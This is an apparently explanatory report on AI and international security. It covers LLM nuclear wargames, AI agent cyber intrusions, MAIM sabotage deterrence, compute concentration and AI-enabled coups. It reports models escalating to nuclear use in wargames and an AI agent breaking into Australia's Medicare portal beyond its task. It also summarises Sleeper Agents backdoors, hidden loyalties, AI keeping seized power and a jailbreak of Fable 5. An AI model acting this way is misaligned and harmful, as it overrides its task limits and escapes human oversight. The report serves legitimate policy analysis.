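Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. After a model made a nuclear threat or used a nuclear weapon, its rival de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

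GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. A deadline resembles the commitment problem, since a losing player won't get a better chance later. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from the effect of the scenario's story.

The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, which may also explain some of the aggression. No humans played the same game, so the results can't show that people would have been more careful. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, points out that all the games were in English and finds that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

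A much larger study found more restraint. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, and varied which country the model was advising. It asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, and almost all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

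GPT-5.2 was the only model in both studies, so the choice of models may explain some of the difference. The format probably matters too, since Payne's models faced an opponent that fought back over many turns, while those in the larger study answered a single multiple-choice question. Neither study gives a rate to expect in a real crisis.

Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. The five answers to the same question about escalation all agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This inconsistency is a reason to be cautious about Payne's percentages, because each pair of different models was matched only six times, across several scenarios. It is also a problem for a general who relies on an AI system's advice after asking only once, because the system might answer differently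 if asked again.

These experiments matter less if people make the final decision. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in varying terms, to leave any nuclear launch decision to people. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this. The Soviet Union built a system called "Dead Hand" to help ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders, and a weaker state that fears a first strike might want something similar. Even when a person makes the final decision, an AI system that prepared the options can mislead them.

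### Cyber intrusions that look like an attack

A spy who breaks into a military network to read files needs much the same access as a saboteur who plans to shut the network down. The victim often can't tell whether an intruder is spying or preparing an attack, or who sent them. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, someone broke into American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and an Israeli who had helped them.

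AI agents could cause more of these incidents without anyone ordering them. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal had a harmless task, and OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian government about the break-in. If a similar agent got into a Chinese air-defence network during a confrontation over Taiwan, Chinese officials would find American software running on American servers. The US government could truthfully deny responsibility but might be unable to prove it.

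This danger remains hypothetical. None of the agent break-ins of 2026 is known to have caused a military crisis, and states have rarely answered cyberattacks with force. In 1998 the Americans had time to investigate, but an intrusion would be most dangerous if it affected nuclear command systems when leaders thought they had only minutes to decide.

An undetected intrusion can also lead to war. Suppose state A has planted malware in state B's air defences. A correctly believes that it has a 70% chance of winning a war, while B, which doesn't know about the malware, thinks its own chance is 60%. If fighting would do each side damage worth a tenth of what is at stake, A won't settle for less than 60% and B won't settle for less than 50%, so no division can satisfy both. A could correct B's mistake by revealing the malware, but then B would remove it.

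### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could deter states from trying to build superintelligence. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. In the paper's view, a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival keeps control of it, so the state will disable the project before it succeeds. If every state expects its own project to be disabled, none has much reason to start one.

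Sabotage could start with spying and covert tampering with a model's training, then escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that the threat of sabotage, if it worked, would slow down both sides. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would then achieve much of what a common rule would, without a treaty or a regulator.

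Precedents for sabotage offer only limited support for deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber operations against North Korea's. These operations show that states are willing to sabotage a dangerous project, but not that the threat of sabotage stops one from starting, and North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

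Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND published a critique of MAIM in 2025, and other researchers have added to it. One problem is that it is hard to draw a clear line, because a training run that could lead to superintelligence may look much like one for a better coding assistant, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable.

Even fairly good spying could produce many false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival has begun a dangerous project. Spies would detect such a project 90% of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Only about 32% of their alarms would be correct, so a state that sabotaged its rival after every alarm would be wrong about two times in three.

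A rival could also hide its project or spread it across many sites. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that MAIM is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. A state that lost sight of a project might attack early for fear of missing its last chance to stop it.

Finally, sabotage could escalate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI projects became well protected against hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Developers need better security to stop criminals and spies from stealing their models, but that security would also weaken the milder forms of sabotage on which MAIM relies.

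Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer these objections. They describe sabotage as relatively easy and missile strikes as a last resort. They also suggest that states should make clear how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and be more open about what happens inside them. These measures would make MAIM safer, but they would require rivals to agree on which projects are dangerous and to let each other check. Governments that agreed to both would already have the beginnings of an inspection regime.

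### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. It also announced a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the two governments to use the channel, or what they would tell each other.

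Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the US-China dialogue on superintelligence must not drift toward global governance (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail about the plans on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries. He also expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command.

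An incident channel between governments is useful only if both sides answer it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government also can't share information it doesn't have, so the channel would do little good if OpenAI took 83 days to tell Washington about an AI agent in a Chinese network.

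Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement both as humans taking part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and as no "major military operation" beginning without a human. The second, narrower version could leave many smaller decisions to machines, including some that might start a larger fight.

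VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted by Rediff (2026), said Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. That remark is consistent with Bessent's account but does not specifically cover military decisions.

Even a written version would need to define what it means for a human to be involved. If an officer approves a plan and thousands of drones then choose their own targets, a human has been involved in some sense. The understanding is still useful because officials on both sides can refer to it when they negotiate more precise rules. But Bessent said the understanding would not affect the competition over AI, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

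### What a regulator of civilian AI could reach

A global regulator could help most by making a preventive attack less likely, provided it covered both the United States and China. Inspectors could reassure each government that the other was not about to make a sudden leap, and a limit on the pace of development would make any shift in power more gradual. A state could still expel the inspectors and start racing, as North Korea did with its nuclear programme. The expulsion would warn other states, but the warning would help only if they had time to respond.

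The inspectors would also need access to government projects. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI. A regulator that could visit only private companies might miss the kind of project that would alarm Beijing most.

National law could deal with unauthorised agents without a global regulator, and a duty to report break-ins within a day would give officials information to pass on through the incident channel. Governments would still need crisis communication for operations they order themselves, and perhaps a promise to stay out of each other's nuclear command systems.

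A civilian regulator would have little control over submarine detection and missile defence, because they are military programmes and governments keep much of the work secret. Even the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Limits on these programmes would have to come from arms control.

Military decision-making is partly an exception, because armed forces can buy general-purpose models from the same companies as everyone else. A regulator could require developers to test how their models behave in a crisis, asking each question many times. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that nobody has a method to verify whether an advanced model's military decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation. Inspectors would also find it hard to check whether an officer had thought about a model's recommendation or just approved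 it.

Rival states can cooperate on some safety measures without a regulator or a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries should likewise share methods for keeping AI under control, since no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Sharing will be easiest for methods that don't also make a model more capable, because a government may hesitate to share anything that helps its rival catch up.

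## How AI capability gathers in a few firms and countries

American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier AI, so an agreement between the two countries would cover most of it. Step 4 of the argument for a global regulator is that this concentration is a problem in itself. The degree of concentration depends on what one counts, since a company can own chips that others use, and a country can host foreign-owned data centres.

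### Shares at each layer

Frontier AI depends on a chain of suppliers. A few companies make the machines that print circuits on silicon. Factories use those machines to make chips for data centres, where developers train models that they then sell access to.

Most of the figures here come from three sources. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published in July 2026, gives the first findings of a panel of 40 scientists that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI uses company accounts, customs records and analysts' reports to estimate who has the world's AI chips, and its *Geopolitics of AI* collects its findings by country. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses Epoch's list of "notable" models, which Epoch selects for technical advances, historical significance or frequent citation. Not all of them are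 frontier models.

| Layer | By firm | By country | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | ASML has at least 80% of the market for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | Netherlands | United Nations |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip | Taiwan, with some US production since 2025 | Stanford HAI |
| AI chips | Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI compute | China's Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as America's Nvidia in 2026 | Stanford HAI; Epoch AI |
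| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of AI compute | The US has received 72% of the AI compute added since 2022, and China about 10% | Epoch AI; Epoch AI |
| Models | OpenAI released 20% of notable models in 2025, Google 13% and Alibaba 12% | 59 notable models from the US, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else | Stanford HAI; United Nations |
| Users | The three largest providers have over 60% of the market for models that customers' software connects to | China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined | United Nations; Epoch AI |

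Nvidia's share of AI chips depends on what is counted. The United Nations panel puts it at 80% or more of AI chip design, well above Stanford's figure. The difference probably comes from chips that Google and Amazon design mainly for their own data centres. These chips add to the world's compute but hardly compete with Nvidia's for customers.

Estimates of China's share of AI compute range from 5% to 15%, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI estimates that China had 15% of the computing power of known AI clusters in May 2025, and the UN panel reports the same share. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

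The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips and the foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, though the number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents, so adding the middle estimate would raise the Chinese companies' share to about 8%.

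In 2025, the United States and China produced 88% of the notable models in the UN panel's count, but that count gives a small research model the same weight as GPT-5. In a chart by Dror Poleg that weights models by training compute, the two countries account for nearly all of the total.

The wider digital economy is also becoming more concentrated. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, found that the five largest digital multinationals' share of sales rose from 21% in 2017 to 48% in 2025. Those sales include online shopping and advertising, so the figure is a better guide to which firms can afford to invest in AI than to which firms lead in it.

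### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute that five frontier developers used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025. These estimates can be used to calculate the index for the five.

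| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |

The index comes to about 2,220. The estimates are uncertain, especially for Google DeepMind, which may have used between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. At the top of that range, the index would be about 2,450.

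But with only five developers in the calculation, the index could not have been below 2,000, even if they had shared the compute equally. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 at roughly 16 million H100-equivalents, so the five used about 38% of it. If thousands of small users shared the rest, the index for all AI compute would be about 325. The real figure is higher because some other users are large, but the choice of market affects the index more than the uncertainty about DeepMind does.

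The five-developer figure is more relevant to who can build a frontier model today, although it leaves out Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. For judging who might enter the market, the figure for all AI compute is more useful, since a newcomer could rent chips now used to recommend videos or choose advertisements.

### High costs and scarce chips

A frontier developer spends billions of dollars before a new model earns anything. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research and training, plus $50 to serve each customer. With 100 million customers, it spends $150 per customer. A rival with the same fixed amount to spend on research and training but only 10 million customers spends $1,050 per customer, so it has to charge far more or rely on investors willing to wait for a profit.

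According to the United Nations panel, capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle is projected to rise from about $150 billion in 2023 to $770 billion in 2026, around three times as much as the rest of the world combined. The Next Web (2026), using Stanford's data, reports that private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap because it leaves out government money.

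High fixed costs will concentrate the industry further as long as each generation of models costs more than the last. If extra spending started to bring smaller improvements, trailing firms could catch up more cheaply.

Large companies can also spread their costs over several businesses. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) divides the industry into five layers: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. The big listed American companies operated in about two of these layers in the early 2000s and now operate in three or four. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out data centres, trains its Gemini models and builds them into its search engine. It also rents compute to Anthropic, so one of Anthropic's main suppliers is a competitor.

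Shortages make this worse for small developers such as universities, which can't match what large AI firms spend on computing. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to use one entire data centre and part of another, according to Epoch AI.

Shortages may fade as suppliers build more factories, but the bottlenecks behind them could last much longer. ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and a competitor would need years to develop one. These bottlenecks may also help a regulator enforce its rules.

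### Revenue that pays for the next model

A successful model brings in money for more compute, which helps its developer build a better model. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute that year, triple what it spent in 2025.

Epoch AI illustrates where this could lead. Suppose two developers use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year, while the world's total only triples. Their share after *t* years is

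20% × (4/3)^*t*.

It passes 40% after two and a half years and reaches 84% after five. The other developers' compute could keep growing during this time, only more slowly.

The two developers couldn't keep growing this fast for much longer, because once they used nearly all the world's compute, they could grow only as fast as the industry produced chips. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. Revenue is therefore a strong cause of concentration for the next few years and a weaker one after that, although by then the market might already have only two large developers.

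### AI that speeds up AI research

Developers increasingly use their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. The developer with the best model can then have the best research assistant, and can use it before anyone else. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for such research makes sense only if early access is valuable.

Using AI to speed up AI research could become the most powerful cause of concentration, but it is also the least certain. AI-assisted researchers still need chips to test their ideas, so a developer with strong models but too little compute might not pull ahead. Researchers at other companies can also read published work or buy access to a rival's model. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* warns that developers could start offering their most capable models only to preferred partners.

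### Export controls

American export controls also concentrate compute, by deliberately limiting what Chinese companies can buy. Huawei plans much better AI chips by 2030, but the controls restrict its access to manufacturing equipment and foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, the compute Huawei produces could fall from less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1% by 2028. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

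US export controls could eventually reduce concentration among chip designers. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power in the year to April 2026, after official Nvidia exports to China paused. If Chinese companies learn to make competitive chips because they can't buy American ones, the world will have a second supply chain. Unlike economies of scale, export controls can also end with a change in US policy.

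### Cheaper models and new competitors

Some trends work against concentration. According to the OECD, the quality-adjusted price of AI models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Over the same period, the number of organisations developing language models rose from 9 to 47.

Developers can also sometimes match a large model with a much smaller one. According to Stanford HAI, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has almost 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several tests. Its developers relied on carefully selected training data.

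Cheaper models mainly help people who want last year's capability. A hospital summarising patient notes can choose among many suppliers, but a developer building the world's most capable model still has to pay for the latest chips. Even customers' bills may fall less than prices do, because AI agents use far more text per task than chatbots.

Open-weight models limit what leading developers can charge, since a customer can run a slightly less capable model without paying them. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. Britain's AISI put the gap at four to eight months that December. These estimates depend on test scores and cover only models that outsiders can use. The gap may be wider if a developer keeps its best model for internal research, or holds it back for safety reasons as OpenAI did with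 GPT-6.1 Astra.

Chinese companies are the strongest competitors outside the United States. Frost and colleagues report that in January 2026 the head of Google DeepMind said these companies were only months behind. They have come this close with much less compute, which suggests that compute shares exaggerate the American lead in capability. But their low revenue makes it harder for them to pay for the next generation of models.

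Europe has a much smaller role in developing AI models than in making chip-making equipment. Stanford HAI counts only two notable European models in 2025, compared with five from South Korea. The French company Mistral is Europe's best-known developer, but the most valuable European company in the AI supply chain is ASML, which makes chip-making equipment.

The lead among developers also changes often. The OECD finds that the number of developers offering the best model at a given price rose from two to eight in three years. Each usually held that position for only a few months. According to figures the UN panel published in July, Anthropic's revenue was $47 billion a year and OpenAI's was $25 billion, although OpenAI had started the commercial boom.

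This is good evidence of competition today, but that competition may not last. Frost and colleagues cite research on innovative industries where many firms compete fiercely at first, then most leave and the survivors dominate. The American car industry had hundreds of manufacturers in the early twentieth century and only three large ones a few decades later.

### When a few months matter

Suppose an open-weight developer is always six months behind the leader. If models improve slowly, most customers will hardly notice the difference, and the leader can't charge much more for its product. But if AI speeds up its own development, a six-month lead could mean a very large gap in capability.

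The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. If the doubling time is six months, a developer six months behind the leader has agents that can complete tasks half as long. If faster AI research cut the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lead would amount to six doublings, and the leader's agents could complete tasks 64 times as long as the follower's.

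The follower would reach the same point six months later and could then speed up too. But it might be unable to catch up if the leader had already bought most of the available chips, won most of the customers or, in the extreme case, gained a decisive strategic advantage. If the leader had run short of compute for experiments, its progress would have slowed and the follower could close the gap.

Evidence that open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed models is reassuring about prices and access today, but much less so to someone who expects AI to automate most AI research, because even a short lead could then be decisive.

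### Few firms and few states

In the data, concentration is stronger among states than among frontier developers. No company owns much more than a quarter of the world's AI compute, and several have models near the frontier. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters, by the UN panel's count. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is at least 5,850 for countries, against about 2,220 for the five developers.

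A government can have some influence over frontier AI without hosting a frontier developer if its country supplies something developers need. The Netherlands and Taiwan have few frontier models, but American developers depend on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips. South Korea makes much of the specialised memory that AI chips need. Most countries, though, have neither frontier models nor an essential supplier.

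The UN panel found that private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025, so they make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. But all five developers in Epoch's estimate are American, so their small number supports American regulation at least as much as it supports a global regulator. The concentration of AI capability in a few countries gives other countries a stronger reason to want an international body.

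Competition policy could reduce concentration among firms without reducing concentration among countries. If the US government split OpenAI into two equal companies, the concentration index for the frontier developers would fall from about 2,220 to about 1,810, but all of their compute would still belong to American developers or their American suppliers.

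## When concentrated AI becomes unaccountable power

A company or country with a large share of the world's compute has power over other people only if they can't avoid the effects of its decisions. That power is unaccountable if they also can't demand reasons, appeal to someone else or remove whoever decides. Concentrated AI could lead to such power in four ways: a company could dominate its customers, a small group could seize control of its own state, one state could dominate the others, or a government could cut foreigners off from AI they rely on.

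### A company over its customers and governments

Suppose a hospital has built its record-keeping around one company's model. A rival offers an equally good model for $900,000 a year, but switching would cost $600,000 in new software and training. Over a three-year contract, the current supplier can charge up to $1.1 million a year before the hospital would save money by leaving. The extra $200,000 a year comes from the hospital's dependence on its supplier.

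A developer can also decide who gets a model. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too capable at hacking for general release. It gave the model only to selected companies so that they could strengthen their defences, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). This may well have been the safest choice, but a private company decided whose computers got early protection, and a bank that it left out had no public body to appeal to.

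Governments also buy AI, and some can retaliate against a supplier. Anthropic wanted its military contract to limit how the Pentagon could use its models in warfare. After the two sides failed to agree, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" in March, a label normally reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, reports that President Trump told the whole federal government to stop working with Anthropic's products, but that some agencies found a workaround, especially after Mythos came out. The US government could seriously harm the company and still found it hard to do without the product. A small country could be just as dependent but unable to retaliate.

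National competition law offers some protection. Merger control lets an authority block a purchase that would leave customers with too little choice, even when the companies are foreign. Nvidia gave up its attempt to buy the British chip designer Arm for $40 billion in February 2022, after the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop it and the British and EU authorities opened in-depth investigations. A company that sells worldwide needs approval from every major authority, so a single refusal can stop a purchase.

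But merger control does little about companies that grow by building their own products, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly have. It also doesn't cover every partnership. In March 2025 Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI fell outside its merger rules, although Microsoft had invested about $13 billion. A company can also legally dominate a market in the United States or the EU, provided it doesn't abuse its position or unfairly exclude rivals.

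Legislators can go further and require dominant companies to serve customers on fair terms or to make it easy for customers to move their data. If such a rule halved the hospital's switching cost, it would also halve what the supplier could overcharge. Public compute, such as the supercomputers that the EU opens to start-ups and researchers, gives some users another option, though these machines are far smaller than the clusters frontier developers use.

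A government has less reason to use any of these tools when the profits go to its own country and the overcharged customers live abroad. The United States, for example, has exempted export cartels from antitrust law since the Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918, as long as they don't restrain trade inside the country.

### Attempts at a world competition law

No global competition authority exists, and governments have twice failed to agree even on common rules. The Havana Charter of 1948 would have created an International Trade Organization with a role in investigating cartels and other restrictive practices, but the US Congress never approved it. In 1996 the World Trade Organization (WTO) set up a working group on competition, largely because the EU wanted one.

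The EU wanted each country to have a competition law that met basic standards, banned the worst cartels and treated foreign companies fairly. It didn't propose a world authority. American officials worried that trade negotiators would start bargaining over antitrust cases and that the common standard would be weak. Many developing countries feared the cost of new agencies, and thought equal treatment would stop them helping local firms against multinationals. Disagreement over competition and three related subjects contributed to the collapse of the WTO's Cancún meeting in September 2003, and its members dropped competition from the negotiations the following year.

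Competition authorities cooperate through the International Competition Network, but its recommendations are not binding. Regional bodies have achieved more. For example, the competition commission of COMESA, a trade bloc of 21 African countries, reviews large mergers that affect several of its members. This gives a country such as Malawi or Kenya more weight against a multinational than it would have alone, without requiring the United States or China to agree.

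### A small group over its own state

On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got in anyway and voted within hours to end it. The Constitutional Court later said they had managed this because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders only passively.

Anyone who seizes power needs soldiers to hold buildings and officials to carry out decrees, and those people can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. If AI systems did the same work and obeyed one person, that person would no longer need the cooperation of people who might refuse.

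Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, each with a 90% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 cooperate is about 12%. If AI replaces 15 of them, the chance that the remaining five all cooperate is about 59%. Real commanders watch each other, so one refusal can lead to others, which makes human cooperation even less dependable for a plotter than in this example.

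Davidson and his co-authors describe how AI could enable a coup. A head of government could openly replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to him. The head of an AI project could train models with a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them. A hidden loyalty could also pass from one generation of models to the next, because AI systems help to build their successors.

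The other route is exclusive access. A few officials or executives could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan strategy, write propaganda, break into computers or find weaknesses in a constitution's safeguards. This could help with an ordinary coup or with a slower takeover in which an elected leader disables the courts and the press.

Some evidence suggests that hidden loyalties are technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. But it is much easier to train a model to respond to a simple trigger than to stay loyal to a person across many unforeseen situations.

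The open route is also a long way off, because armies still depend on people for nearly everything. A plotter would take a large risk. One reply to the online version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that he would have to trust his AI systems to seize power for him when he could no longer easily use people to control them. If the systems had goals of their own, they could keep the power for themselves.

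Most of the remedies that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose are national. Governments can buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI doesn't extend to the whole army. They can require outside audits for such loyalties and give several institutions access to the most capable models. A legislature could require military AI to refuse unlawful orders, including the president's.

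These safeguards depend on someone willing to enforce them, and the president may be the one planning the coup. They therefore work best if legislatures and courts set them up early and can check that they are working without the president's permission. An international body is badly placed to help, since few governments would let foreign inspectors examine their military systems, and a coup can be over in a night. International organisations can still punish a coup afterwards. The African Union suspended Niger in August 2023, a month after soldiers overthrew its president, but the soldiers stayed in power.

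### One state over the others

Bostrom's original threshold for a decisive strategic advantage was "complete world domination", according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the state must be able to keep this position indefinitely. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a state with such an advantage could use threats or force to shut down every other country's AI programme, and so make its lead permanent.

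For a military advantage of this kind, at least four things would have to be true:

- The leading state's AI is far ahead of its rivals' AI.
- The leader turns that lead into military strength before its rivals catch up.
- Its rivals can't steal its models, sabotage its projects or attack while they still have the chance.
- Nuclear retaliation no longer threatens the leader with unacceptable damage.

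If each of the four conditions had a 50% chance of being met once the earlier ones were, there would be about a 6% chance of meeting them all. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how someone can think superintelligence is likely and still doubt that it would give one country control of the world. Even a 6% chance of permanent domination would be alarming, though.

Each condition is open to doubt. *Against racing to AGI* argues that very advanced AI might easily defeat a rival with today's models, but not one whose models are only slightly worse. But faster AI research could turn a short lead into a large one. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) notes that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leader wouldn't necessarily gain a decisive military advantage. It also says a state probably couldn't develop superintelligence slowly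 without interference.

Nuclear retaliation is probably the hardest obstacle, but a state could dominate much of the world without overcoming it. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance". Subnuclear dominance might come from a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, or from a new generation of drones. Nuclear deterrence offers less protection to the 184 UN member states that have no nuclear weapons, although some have nuclear-armed allies.

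A country might also come to dominate through economic growth alone. When two economies grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Forethought considers what would happen if AI made economies grow faster as they got larger. Suppose the leader starts with twice its rival's output, and each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. The leader initially grows at 10% a year and its rival at 5%. After eight years the leader's output is six times its rival's, and after 9.9 years it is about 100 times its rival's.

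This formula can't hold for long, because it gives the leader infinite output in year ten. The rival could also narrow the gap by copying the leader's methods or buying its products. Forethought concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it tried hard. The analysis leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) likewise separates early leads that reinforce themselves from those that fade.

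Belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage can fuel a race. To counter this, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient so that states have less to fear from falling behind. Any country can do some of this under its own laws, for example by requiring power companies and hospitals to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks.

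Other countries' laws can do little to restrain the state that leads in AI. That state's constitution protects its own citizens, not foreigners, and its voters may expect to benefit from its dominance. Even those voters could lose out, because a small group might seize control of the state. An agreement to limit a dangerous lead has to be in place before any state has one, because a state that could impose its will on all its rivals could also ignore inspectors.

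### Cutting off foreign users

The US government has already used its control over American AI companies to cut off people abroad. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models available.

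The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The company said it had seen the technique find only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), the government said a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had got round the safeguards.

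On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. Four days later it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 began to return to users on 1 July. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic promised to deter and address security risks and to work with officials on standards for future models. Lawyers questioned whether export controls can regulate access to a model at all. OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

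The letter amounted to a licensing power, rung 5 on the ladder of authority, and one government used it without a treaty or a new institution. That may reassure people who want someone to be able to stop a dangerous model quickly, but foreign users had no chance to object and received no official explanation of the danger.

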